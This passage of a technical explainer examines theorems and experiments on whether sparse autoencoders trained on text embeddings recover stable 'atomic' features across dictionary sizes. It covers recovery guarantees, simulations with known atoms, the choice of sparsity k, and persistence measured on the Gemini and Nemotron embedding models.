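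For typical directions, the cost of a smaller dictionary is much higher than a doubling. In a further theorem they prove that, for almost every choice of atomic directions, an exact dictionary with $M' < M$ directions has a description length of at least

$$1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $M'$ is larger than $d$. In embeddings of 3,072 numbers, removing 10% of the directions would push the description length above 300.

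### The recovery principle

Real SAEs reconstruct vectors only approximately, and they presumably have fewer directions than there are atoms. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, is about dictionaries like these. It depends on how common each atom is. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of atom $i$, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. The tail mass beyond $m$ is the total prevalence of all the atoms after the first $m$:

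$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \cdots + p_M.$$

The theorem assumes that every text contains exactly $K$ atoms, so $T(m)$ is the average number of a text's atoms that are not among the $m$ most common. If $K=8$ and $T(m)=0.5$, texts contain on average 7.5 atoms from the $m$ most common and 0.5 from the rest.

Under Theorem 2, an SAE of size $m$ recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

The constant $C$ depends on how accurate the recovery has to be, but not on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means two things here. The SAE has a direction whose cosine with the atom's direction is above some chosen $\eta < 1$. It also has a feature whose activation, cut off at some threshold, predicts whether the atom is present with an F1 score above $\eta$. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and is 1 when both are perfect.)

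The tail mass $T(m)$ limits how large a good SAE's error can be. An SAE of size $m$ could keep only the $m$ most common atoms, with an average squared error of at most $K\,T(m)$. The theorem assumes that training gets within a constant factor $C_0$ of the best possible loss, so the trained SAE's error is at most $C_0K\,T(m)$. An SAE that missed or distorted a common atom would make a sizeable error on many of the texts containing it, so its average error would grow with $p_i$. If $p_i$ is large enough compared with $T(m)$, that error would exceed $C_0K\,T(m)$.

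Persistence follows as a corollary. $T(m)$ gets smaller as $m$ grows, so an atom that meets the condition at size 4,096 also meets it at every larger size. The SAEs at these sizes each have a direction close to that atom, so these directions are close to each other. By the same geometry as for two matches of one feature, they are certain to match at 0.7 once $\eta$ reaches about 0.92. The number of persistent features is then at least the number of atoms that meet the condition. The corollary does not imply that every persistent feature is an atom.

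### How the proof works

The proof first matches sets of features and then narrows them down to single features. Suppose $K=2$. Texts about tennis and England lie in the plane spanned by those two atoms, and texts about tennis and cats lie in another plane. The planes cross in a line, which is the direction for "tennis". If an SAE reconstructs both groups of texts well, using one pair of its own directions for each group, its two planes must nearly coincide with the atomic ones and cross in nearly the same line. The two learned pairs share one direction, which is close to "tennis".

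The hard part is showing that the SAE uses a single pair of directions for each plane. It could in principle cover the plane with patches and use different directions in each, and a larger dictionary has more ways to do this. The isometry property rules this out by forcing nearby points to have similar descriptions. Peng and colleagues start with a ball of points in the space spanned by $K$ atoms and find a smaller ball in which one learned direction is always active. Inside that ball they find a still smaller one in which a second direction is also always active, and they continue until all $K$ active directions are fixed.

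Small errors can grow when the learned spaces are intersected. If each learned space differs from its atomic counterpart by at most $r$, the intersections differ by at most $r(1+2K/\gamma)$, which is $129r$ when $K=32$ and $\gamma=0.5$.

Peng and colleagues say they proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI to prove the final ones, and then reviewed and edited the proofs. They also published formal versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. This makes a logical mistake less likely, but it does not show whether the assumptions hold for real embeddings.

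### How many atoms the guarantee covers

Suppose prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, so that $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. If there are far more than $m$ atoms, the sum of $1/j^2$ over all ranks beyond $m$ is about $1/m$. The condition then becomes

$$\frac{1}{i^2} \ge \frac{C}{m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad i \le \sqrt{m/C}.$$

With $C=1$, the guarantee covers the 64 most common atoms at $m=4{,}096$ and the 362 most common at $m=131{,}072$. (Prevalence can't follow this law at the very top if texts contain many atoms, because no atom can be in more than 100% of texts. Flattening the top of the curve leaves the counts unchanged.)

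The result depends heavily on how steeply prevalence falls. These are the approximate numbers of atoms covered for several power laws, again with $C=1$ and far more atoms than directions.

| Prevalence proportional to | Atoms covered at $m=4{,}096$ | Atoms covered at $m=131{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/i^{1.2}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $1/i^{1.6}$ | 16 | 60 |
| $1/i^{2}$ | 64 | 362 |
| $1/i^{2.4}$ | 147 | 1,111 |

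For power laws with an exponent of 1 or less, the tail mass keeps growing with the number of atoms, and there is no general guarantee.

In the real embeddings, about 70% of the features of size-4,096 SAEs persist, or nearly 3,000 features. The theorem guarantees only a minimum of 64, so it is consistent with this result but doesn't explain most of the persistence. It would also have been consistent with 95% of the features disappearing. The guaranteed share shrinks as dictionaries grow, from 1.6% at 4,096 features to 0.3% at 131,072.

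Setting $C=1$ is also very generous. For $K=8$, the proof's formulas make $C$ larger than $10^{190}$, even if every other quantity has its most favourable value. Most of this comes from the shrinking balls, whose radius falls by a factor of at least 128 at each of eight steps before the proof raises the result to the tenth power. With a constant that large, the theorem guarantees nothing for any SAE that leaves out even a tiny tail of atoms. The theorem is still useful qualitatively, because it shows that recovery depends on prevalence relative to the tail and that the constant doesn't grow with dictionary size. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and suggest this is partly because it has to hold for every dictionary with a low enough loss, including ones that training would be unlikely to find.

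### Parents and children

Theorem 2 doesn't apply when one atom is present only if another is, as with "jazz" and "music". Theorem 3 covers a simple version of this case, with $N$ families of atoms that each have one parent and two children, so $M=3N$. Every text contains the same number of families, and each of these contributes its parent and exactly one of its children. Both children must have a reasonable chance of being chosen.

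An SAE of size $m$ then recovers all three members of any family whose prevalence satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\,T(\lfloor m/3\rfloor),$$

where $p_i$ and $T$ now count families instead of atoms. If the prevalence of families falls as $1/i^2$ and $C=1$, an SAE of size 4,096 recovers 36 families, or 108 features.

Recovery here applies only to activations because the data don't determine the direction of a child feature that never occurs without its parent, as the identity for "music" and "jazz" showed.

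If the theorem applies to real texts, a large enough SAE should have a feature for "music" as well as features for its genres. Peng and colleagues then test this with labelled hierarchies. Real hierarchies are less tidy than the theorem's, because a text can be about music without being about any particular genre, or about two genres at once. Peng and colleagues prove the result only for two children, though they expect it to extend to more.

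### How well the premises fit real embeddings

Theorem 2 requires each vector to be a sum of exactly $K$ atoms, with no remainder. The training texts of Peng and colleagues range from queries such as "what is gruyere" to long passages, which they cut off at 10,000 characters for the Gemini model. A long passage very likely expresses more than a short query. They describe the fixed number of atoms as a simplification, and a version that allowed it to vary might well be provable. Requiring no remainder is a more serious restriction, because it assumes the strictest form of the linear representation hypothesis.

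The SAE must also use $k=K$, and nobody knows $K$. The main SAEs used values of $k$ from 32 to 128, so they cannot all have met this condition. Peng and colleagues gave smaller dictionaries a smaller $k$. One argument for this is that a text contains, on average, only $K-T(m)$ of the $m$ most common atoms, so a small dictionary that had learned exactly those atoms would have fewer to use. But the theorem covers only dictionaries with the same $K$ at every size.

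Whenever one atom is present, any other atom must be absent with probability at least $\rho$, for some fixed $\rho > 0$. The constant $C$ grows as $\rho$ shrinks, so pairs that nearly always occur together weaken the guarantee even if they don't break it. Such pairs seem to be common. Peng and colleagues find 114,762 pairs of features in their largest Gemini SAE in which the broader feature is active in at least 70% of the cases where the narrower one is. Theorem 3 allows for such pairs only within its tidy families.

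Training has to come within a constant factor of the best possible loss, which is difficult to check because nobody knows what that loss is. An efficient algorithm also may not be able to find the right dictionary, even though it is unique. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) addresses both uniqueness and efficient recovery, and presents an efficient algorithm with a proof of recovery, but only for dictionaries with as many directions as the vectors have coordinates. SAEs have many more directions. They also have to compute activations in one step, whereas the theorem allows any rule for choosing them.

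Finally, the learned dictionary, like the atoms, must satisfy the isometry property. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce this. Peng and colleagues keep each direction at length one and minimise reconstruction error, with an extra term to revive features that have stopped activating, but they do not prevent directions from being similar or nearly cancelling. If an SAE learned two directions with a cosine of 0.98, $\gamma$ could be at most 0.14.

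This premise rules out some of the composites that critics of SAEs worry about. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular atoms, and that a dictionary contains both of them along with their equal mixture, "blue square". Then

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\text{blue} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\text{square} - \text{blue square} = 0,$$

so three directions cancel exactly, and the property fails for any $k$ of 2 or more. It also fails if the dictionary drops the separate colours and shapes and keeps only their combinations, because

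$$\text{blue square} - \text{blue circle} - \text{red square} + \text{red circle} = 0.$$

Leask and colleagues fear that larger dictionaries will fill with combinations like these. The recovery principle doesn't show that training avoids them, since it covers only dictionaries that can't contain all of them. An SAE that learned them would fall outside the theorem, so it wouldn't be a counterexample. This premise limits what the theorem can establish about composites more than any of the others do.

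### Earlier uniqueness theorems

Mathematicians studied when data determine a sparse dictionary long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Their theorems use the spark condition, which requires that no two different descriptions of length $k$ give the same vector. This is weaker than the isometry property because it doesn't require any margin $\gamma$.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an early version in 2006, which Hillar and Sommer (2011) describe in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* as the most general previous result. It required the learned dictionary to satisfy the spark condition too, and its activations to meet several other conditions. Hillar and Sommer removed these requirements. They showed that if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the samples are varied enough, any dictionary with the same $m$ and $k$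 that reproduces the data exactly must be the true one, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

Their proof is easiest to follow for $k=1$. Every sample is then a multiple of a single atom, so a rival dictionary must have a direction along the same line, and one sample per atom is enough. For larger $k$, they take many samples that use the same $k$ atoms. The rival has only finitely many sets of $k$ directions, so with enough samples, at least $k$ of the samples must use the same set. That set then spans the same space as the atoms. Once this holds for every set of $k$ atoms, the individual directions follow. Peng and colleagues also match spaces before directions, but approximately rather than exactly.

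In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) extended the result to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. They also allow the learned dictionary to be too large, in which case it still contains at least some of the true directions. Suppose 4,096 atoms are arranged in a grid of 64 rows and 64 columns, and each sample uses the 64 atoms of one row or one column, so that each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column. A learned dictionary with 100 extra directions must still contain good approximations to at least 3,996 of the atoms, provided there are enough varied samples and it reconstructs all of them closely. The only condition Garfinkle and Hillar place on the learned dictionary itself is a limit on its size.

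| Result | Size of the learned dictionary | Error allowed | Must the learned dictionary satisfy a spark or isometry condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | Same as the true one | None | Yes |
| Hillar and Sommer | Same | None | No |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | Same or somewhat larger | Small on every sample | No |
| Peng and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Same or smaller, or any size if $k<K$ | None | Yes |
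| Peng and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Any, including much smaller | Small on average | Yes |

Unlike the earlier theorems, Theorem 2 addresses dictionaries that are too small. The earlier theorems are of little use here because a dictionary with too few directions can't reconstruct every sample closely. Peng and colleagues instead require a small error only on average, which is why prevalence enters the result, but they bring back a condition on the learned dictionary that the two intermediate results didn't need. Proving the recovery principle without this condition would be a considerable improvement. Checking the condition for a particular SAE is unlikely to be a practical alternative, since Garfinkle and Hillar note that deciding whether a matrix satisfies even the spark condition is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

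The earlier theorems also state how many samples are enough for recovery. For 100 atoms and $k=5$, the number is about 450 million in the 2006 theorem, about 30 billion in that of Garfinkle and Hillar, and about $3\times10^{16}$ in the main theorem of Hillar and Sommer. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may take far fewer samples. Theorem 2 uses the average loss over the whole distribution of texts rather than a finite sample, so it doesn't show that the roughly 90 million embeddings in the training corpus are enough.

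### Simulations with known atoms

Because the proven guarantee is weak, Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data whose atoms they knew. They drew 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions as atoms and made each vector from exactly eight of them, with strengths chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing an atom fell with its rank according to a power law, and they varied the exponent $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 2.4. In a second, hierarchical version, 3,072 atoms formed 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children. Each vector combined the parent and one child from each of four families.

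The SAEs had 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 directions, or one for each atom. The experiments covered five values of $\alpha$ with $k$ fixed at the correct value of 8, and nine values of $k$ from 1 to 32 with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.6. Each setting used three random seeds, which made 468 training runs, each on about a billion vectors.

They counted an atom as recovered by direction if some learned direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, and as recovered by activation if a learned feature predicted its presence with an F1 score of at least 0.8. They looked for the longest run of atoms, starting from the most common, in which the SAE had recovered at least 90%. This measures whether SAEs recover common atoms first, as the theorem implies, while allowing for a few gaps. They concluded that the SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than Theorem 2 guarantees,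 and that $k$ could differ somewhat from the true value without ruining the result.

They also measured persistence as they did for real embeddings, but with a stricter threshold of 0.8. These are averages over three seeds with $\alpha=1.6$ and the correct $k$.

| Data | Matched by | Persistent share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Independent atoms | Activation | 93.6% to 96.1%, depending on dictionary size |
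| Families | Activation | 91.9% to 99.1%, depending on dictionary size |
| Families | Direction | 61.5% at size 128, rising to 91.8% at size 2,048 |

For independent atoms and an SAE of size 2,048, the condition in Theorem 2 covers only about two dozen atoms, even with $C=1$, yet more than 1,900 features persisted. This large gap between the guarantee and the outcome occurs in data known to consist of atoms, so the same gap in real embeddings does not imply that something other than atoms produces the persistence.

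The lower figures for direction in the small hierarchical dictionaries also make sense. When an SAE has only 128 directions for 1,024 families, training favors merging parents with their children. The SAE can still have a feature that is active whenever the parent is.

The simulations show that ordinary training can find the atoms without an isometry constraint, at least on data like these. But the data were favourable because every vector was an exact sum of eight atoms, the directions were random, and, apart from the families, the atoms were chosen almost independently of one another. In real text, a feature such as "tennis" is correlated with many others to varying degrees. The persistent share in real embeddings is also lower, even at a looser threshold, which suggests that at least one of these conditions doesn't hold there.

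### What a wrong k does to correlated features

*Sparse but Wrong* tests SAEs on correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with exactly as many directions as there were true features, so any failure came from $k$ and not from too small a dictionary. They mostly used BatchTopK, a variant in which $k$ is an average over a batch of inputs and so doesn't have to be a whole number.

Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input has two on average. The first feature tends to occur together with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. With $k=2$, the SAE learned all five features perfectly. When they started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with $k=1.8$, it moved away, and its directions for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. When they made the correlations negative,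 the four directions picked up a negative component of the first instead. They suggest that a real SAE might subtract a bit of "Harry Potter" from its direction for "French poetry" because the two rarely occur together.

The SAE changes in this way because mixing reduces the error. If $k$ is too low to include every feature that is present, a direction that contains part of a correlated feature makes up for some of what is left out. In a larger example with 50 features, of which 11 are present on average, an SAE trained with $k=5$ had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features that was also limited to five at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* proves more generally that when $k$ is below the true number of features present, the correct dictionary doesn't minimise the expected error, and small changes towards mixtures reduce it.

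The recovery principle depends on choosing the right $k$. The argument for Theorem 2 is that an SAE with a nearly optimal loss must contain the common atoms. But if $k$ is too low and features are correlated, a dictionary of mixtures has the lowest loss, so better training leads away from the atoms.

Setting $k$ too high does less harm than setting it too low. With 50 features and $k=18$, the SAE still learned many of them correctly, whereas $k=5$ affected every direction. An SAE whose $k$ was lowered during training from 20 to the correct 11 learned the true features, but one whose $k$ was raised from 2 to 11 kept many mixtures. These results are one reason to be cautious about the small SAEs of Peng and colleagues, which have the smallest values of $k$.

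To find the right $k$ when the true features are unknown, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of learned directions. Mixtures that contain the same features resemble each other, so this average should be lowest when mixing is least. In the artificial examples, it was lowest at the true $k$. For SAEs with 32,768 directions trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small open language models, the average rose sharply once $k$ fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best with $k$ near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that use only a few features at a time. The average can be nearly flat over a wide range of $k$, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

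The embedding SAEs all have $k$ below 200, ranging from 32 to 128. The comparison is only suggestive, because the right value depends on the model and the data, and the Gemma and Llama results are for token activations. There may also be no single right value. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, an SAE with $k=750$ seemed to have some features purer than at 200 and others more mixed, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take to mean that $k$ was too low for some features and too high for others.

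However, a low $k$ doesn't necessarily make features less persistent. SAEs of different sizes trained on the same texts are exposed to the same correlations, so they could learn similar mixtures and match each other well. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, setting $k$ far below its true value especially reduced persistence by activation, while directions could persist even when their activation patterns did not. Matching by activation is therefore probably the better way to detect that $k$ is too low, though it would still miss any mixture that two SAEs use on the same texts.

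## How many features persist in text embedding models

Researchers know every atom in a simulation but not in a real embedding model, so they have to test the theory on real models through its predictions. One prediction is that many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in their SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger SAEs. The share was lower for some other sizes, as low as 39%.

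### Two embedding models and nine dictionary sizes

The models are gemini-embedding-2 from Google, whose vectors have 3,072 numbers, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b from Nvidia, whose vectors have 4,096. The texts come from 13 datasets, most of which pair questions with answers or passages. Peng and colleagues embedded each question and each answer separately, which gave 89.8 million Gemini vectors and 89.2 million Nemotron vectors. An error left 600,000 Thai and Telugu passages out of the Nemotron set. MIRACL, a collection of passages in 18 languages, supplies 31% of the vectors, while a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion supplies 0.02%.

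Nvidia fine-tuned the Nemotron model on these 13 datasets, so it may represent them in an unusually orderly way. The fine-tuning doesn't seem to explain the persistence, because the Gemini features persist at least as often in most of the comparisons by direction. But Google may have trained on some of the same data, so a corpus that neither company used would be a better test.

For each model, Peng and colleagues trained nine TopK SAEs, doubling the size each time from 512 to 131,072. They set $k$ to 32 for sizes up to 4,096, to 64 for the next three sizes, and to 128 for the two largest. Each SAE trained on about 2 billion vectors, or about 23 passes through the corpus, except the largest Gemini SAE, which trained for twice as long. For that SAE, they also quadrupled the weight on the term that revives inactive features, because too many features stayed inactive at the usual weight.

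The smaller dictionaries have few directions relative to the number of coordinates in the vectors. The SAE of size 512 has one direction for every six coordinates of a Gemini vector. The SAE of size 4,096 has as many directions as a Nemotron vector has coordinates, and a third more than a Gemini vector has. Researchers usually train SAEs with many times more directions than coordinates, as in the SAEs here of size 32,768 and above. The 70% figure therefore comes from a dictionary smaller than most people would use.

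### Persistence by dictionary size

These are the persistent features by direction, with maximum matching at a threshold of 0.7.

| Size of the small SAE | Larger SAEs compared | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

The number of persistent features grows steadily with dictionary size, as the recovery principle predicts, and it grows faster than the guaranteed minimum. If prevalence fell with the square of rank, that minimum would grow about 2.8-fold each time the dictionary grew eightfold. The Gemini count grows 9.8-fold as dictionary size increases from 512 to 4,096, and 5.3-fold from 4,096 to 32,768.

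The percentages don't follow such a simple pattern. The SAE of size 32,768 has the lowest share of persistent features, although its features have to pass only two comparisons. If each comparison removed the same share of features, independently of the others, each would keep about 94% of the features for Gemini at sizes 512 and 4,096, but only 70% at size 32,768. Failures probably aren't independent, since a feature with no counterpart at 65,536 is likely to lack one at 131,072 too. In that case, the average share kept per comparison is lower than these figures.

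Much of this drop may have little to do with dictionary size. Two Gemini SAEs that differ only in their random seed match on 87.0% of features at size 4,096, but on just 54.5% at size 32,768. Since retraining an SAE at the same size can lose nearly half of its features, a persistence of 48.5% in two larger SAEs is close to what one could expect even if a larger dictionary replaced none of them.

The extra training of the largest Gemini SAE matters most at size 32,768, where that SAE is part of one of only two comparisons. The extra training might help explain why persistence at that size is almost 10 percentage points higher for Gemini than for Nemotron. But it can't be the whole explanation, because when Peng and colleagues replaced the small SAEs with versions trained at a larger $k$ and kept the same two larger ones, persistence was slightly higher for Nemotron.

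### Activations, exclusive pairs and other thresholds

For size 4,096, 59.7% of Gemini features and 66.4% of Nemotron features persist when matched by activation. These figures are lower than those from matching by direction, by 13 percentage points for Gemini and 3 for Nemotron. The shortlist used to find partners accounts for an unknown part of these differences.

The increase in $k$ could also lower the correlations. In an SAE with $k=32$, a feature that ranks fortieth on a text gets an activation of zero. A counterpart with the same direction and rank in an SAE with $k=128$ would still be active. The two activations then differ on every text where both features rank between 33rd and 128th, even though neither feature has split. This effect should be smaller when the $k=128$ activations on those texts are close to zero, because Pearson correlation gives more weight to large differences.

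A feature could pass one test and fail the other, so the percentages don't show how many pass both. If 72.6% of the Gemini features persist by direction and 59.7% by activation, anywhere from 32.3% to 59.7% of the dictionary could persist by both. For Nemotron, the range is 35.8% to 66.4%. The exact overlap would be useful to know because a feature that keeps both its direction and its pattern of activation is a better candidate for an atom than one that keeps only one.

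Peng and colleagues repeated the direction test with exclusive matching, which accepts a pair only if neither feature has another possible partner. The percentages they give for exclusive matching come from a separate comparison of SAEs of size 16,384 trained on different data. The shared portion there was 26% to 59% with maximum matching and 25% to 57% with exclusive matching, so almost every matched feature had a single clear partner. Features probably have several possible partners more often when dictionaries differ in size, so these results don't show that exclusive matching has little effect on persistence.

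They also varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, for both directions and activations. The threshold had a large effect when they compared the biggest Gemini SAE with the biggest Nemotron SAE by activation. About 27,000 features match at 0.5 and about 11,000 at 0.7, so most of the pairs found at the lower threshold are only moderately similar. Dictionaries for the same embedding model should have closer matches, which would make their persistence less sensitive to the threshold. Still, the 70% figure comes from a threshold that admits some equal mixtures of two atoms, and it isn't an estimate of how many features are atoms.

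A control with random weights, like the one Gerasimov and colleagues used for GPT-2, would make these percentages easier to interpret. SAEs trained on the embeddings of an untrained model might also share some features across dictionary sizes, because similar texts would still produce similar vectors. Peng and colleagues do not report such a control, so it is unclear how much of the 70% depends on what the embedding models learned.

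### Does persistence depend on k?

In the main experiment, $k$ rises with dictionary size, so a feature might fail to persist because $k$ changed rather than because the size did. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained new SAEs with $k=128$ at three sizes and compared them with the original larger SAEs.

| Model and size | Original $k$ | Features matched by the same-size SAE with $k=128$ | Persistent, original $k$ | Persistent, $k=128$ |
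|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 512 | 32 | 76.0% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemini, 4,096 | 32 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini, 32,768 | 64 | 50.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron, 512 | 32 | 80.1% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron, 4,096 | 32 | 80.2% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Nemotron, 32,768 | 64 | 55.5% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Persistence falls in five of the six cases, by up to 16 percentage points. At size 4,096, most features still persist in both models, so this result doesn't depend on the original choice of $k$, although the exact percentage does and the original choice was favourable.

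The choice of $k$ can change a dictionary about as much as its size does. At size 4,096, 28.0% of the Gemini features have no match in an SAE of the same size with $k=128$, compared with 27.4% that fail to match at least one of the five larger SAEs. Retraining with the same $k$ leaves 13.0% unmatched, so the random seed could account for roughly half of the change. If features are supposed to belong to the embedding model, their dependence on $k$ needs as much explanation as their dependence on dictionary size.

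This check doesn't hold $k$ constant throughout, because only the small SAE changes. The new SAE of size 512 has $k=128$, but three of the SAEs it is compared with have $k=32$ and three more have $k=64$. The mismatch is arguably worse than before, which could account for some of the lower persistence. At size 4,096, three of the five larger SAEs still have $k=64$.

Size 32,768 is the only size at which all the SAEs in the comparison have $k=128$. Removing the mismatch in $k$ there lowers persistence for Gemini and raises it slightly for Nemotron, leaving both at around 40%. A similar test at size 4,096 could use the SAEs of sizes 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072, which already exist with $k=128$ for both models. It would involve fewer comparisons than the original test, but it would rule out a change in $k$ as a cause of any loss of features.

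Peng and colleagues take the lower persistence as support for the usual practice of raising $k$ with dictionary size. This is plausible, especially for the smallest SAE, which has 512 directions and at $k=128$ can use a quarter of them for every text, so its descriptions are hardly sparse. The larger SAEs can use at most 3.1% of their directions, and the largest only 0.1%, so there is little reason to expect them to learn the same ones. But if the aim is to test persistence, the argument is partly circular, because it favors the values of $k$ at which more features persist. Choosing $k$ independently of persistence, for example by the method Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose, would avoid this problem.

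### Which features persist

Under the recovery principle, common features should persist more often than rare ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with a stricter measure of prevalence than the share of texts on which a feature is active. For each SAE, they took the median of all positive activations, pooled across features and texts, and defined a feature's prevalence as the share of texts on which its activation exceeds that median. This excludes many weak activations that a TopK SAE produces only to reach $k$ active features.

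AUC summarises the relationship between prevalence and persistence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen persistent feature is more prevalent than a randomly chosen feature that doesn't persist, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 would mean that prevalence doesn't help predict persistence.

| Size of the small SAE | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| 32,768 | 0.801 | 0.905 |
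| 65,536 | 0.822 | 0.917 |

Features that never reach the median could inflate these values, since there is little reason to expect an inactive feature to match anything. Without them, the values are still between 0.787 and 0.821 for Gemini and between 0.792 and 0.905 for Nemotron.

The AUC would be 1 if the persistent features were exactly the most prevalent ones. The measured values are lower, so some common features are lost and some rarer ones survive. The proof is consistent with both, because it guarantees recovery only for the most common atoms and doesn't rule it out for others. A common composite could also disappear when its atoms get their own directions.

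The association is weaker in the smallest SAEs. Their features are all fairly common, so there is less variation in prevalence to use for prediction. Small dictionaries may also contain more composites, and a common composite could be just as likely to break up as a rare one. Either explanation fits the theory, but Peng and colleagues don't test which is right.

Prevalence alone can't show that the persistent features are atoms. A common feature affects the reconstruction error more and provides more examples to learn from, so two SAEs are more likely to both learn it, whatever it represents. If two atoms nearly always occurred together, their mixture would be common, and SAEs of every size might learn it.

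Peng and colleagues find that common features are more likely than rare ones to keep a match, which is some evidence against the view that larger dictionaries fill up with combinations. An SAE gains most by combining features that are often active, because each combination then saves an active direction on many texts. If that view were right, we might expect common features such as "blue" to be the first replaced by features such as "blue square". However, these AUC values cover only directions, and a direction for "blue" can persist while its activation shrinks.

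### Broad features and k-means clusters

Peng and colleagues find that larger SAEs have about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow features. If larger dictionaries only replaced broad features with narrow ones, the most prevalent features should instead become less prevalent as the dictionary grows.

They contrast this with k-means, a standard method that divides data into a chosen number of clusters, k, and assigns each text to the cluster with the nearest centre. (This k is unrelated to sparsity.) They ran it on the full set of embeddings with 512, 4,096, 16,384 and 131,072 clusters. As the number of clusters increased, the whole distribution of cluster sizes shifted downwards, and the broad clusters disappeared.

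This happens because k-means assigns each text to only one cluster. If it puts an article about John Coltrane in a "jazz" cluster, the article can't also be in the "music" cluster. An SAE with $k=128$ can use features for music, jazz and Coltrane at the same time, and the largest Gemini SAE contains all three. The comparison therefore shows that SAEs use their ability to assign several features to one text, which k-means lacks, but not that anything in the embeddings forces SAEs to keep their broad features.

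Some of the difference also follows from arithmetic. The prevalences of all k-means clusters add up to 100%, so the average is $1/m$ for $m$ clusters. An SAE with $m$ features has at most $k$ positive activations per text, and at most half of all positive activations can exceed the median, so the average prevalence of its features is at most $k/(2m)$.

| Features or clusters | SAE limit in the main experiment | SAE limit with $k=128$ | k-means average |
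|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 0.20% |
| 4,096 | 0.39% | 1.6% | 0.024% |
| 131,072 | 0.049% | 0.049% | 0.00076% |

In the main experiment, the limit for SAEs falls 64-fold from the smallest SAE to the largest, while the k-means average falls 256-fold. The rising $k$ gives larger SAEs extra room for broad features. Peng and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods with $k$ fixed at 128, which is fairer because the limit for SAEs then also falls 256-fold. If some features stay broad under this constraint, others must be rarer to compensate, which would produce the long tail. Peng and colleagues describe the curves as consistent with the recovery principle and don't claim that the curves identify atoms.

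The median differs between SAEs, which complicates comparisons across sizes. An SAE with a larger $k$ probably has more weak activations and so a lower median, which could make a feature seem more prevalent even if it hasn't changed. Having the same number of broad features also doesn't mean having the same ones, but the matching results suggest that many of them are the same, at least for SAEs of medium size and above.

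What counts as broad also depends on the corpus. The largest Gemini SAE has a feature for the sentence "Percent Daily Values are based on a 2,000 calorie diet" and another for a standard template for listing calories per serving. Such repeated text could easily produce stable features. These features would reflect real regularities in the data, but few people would consider them basic concepts.

### An earlier comparison on scientific abstracts

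As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the preprint or a reply to it. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an abstract from the machine learning conference ICML, describes the same theory and reports stable features in SAEs trained on two large embedding models. It seems to be an earlier version of the same work, so it doesn't provide separate evidence.

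The closest independent evidence comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who in 2024 compared SAEs of different sizes trained on OpenAI embeddings. They trained separate SAEs on 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, ranging in size from 3,072 to 12,288 directions, with $k$ from 16 to 128. Their experiment was much smaller, with only about 30 astronomy abstracts per direction for an SAE of size 9,216, compared with nearly 700 texts per direction for the largest Gemini SAE.

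For each feature in the larger SAE, O'Neill and colleagues found the most similar direction in the smaller one. These similarities fell as either the dictionary size or $k$ increased, which they interpret as larger SAEs learning more specialised features. The result is compatible with high persistence, because even if an SAE with 9,216 features contained perfect copies of all 3,072 features of a smaller one, two thirds of its features would be new, and many of these would have low similarities.

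They also counted features that recur at three sizes, which comes closer to measuring persistence. With $k=16$, more than 1,100 features of an SAE of size 3,072, or about 36%, had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.95 at both 6,144 and 9,216. This is well below the roughly 70% that Peng and colleagues report, but the threshold is far stricter. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so an even mixture of two perpendicular atoms can't match either of them. Two counterparts of the same feature must also have a cosine of at least 0.8 with each other.

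The number of recurring features dropped sharply as $k$ increased. One sentence in the appendix states the opposite trend, but the counts and the main text both show a drop. Peng and colleagues also found less persistence when they raised $k$ in their small SAEs. This may be because an SAE with a large $k$ and few directions uses some of those directions to fit small details, which could easily differ between SAEs.

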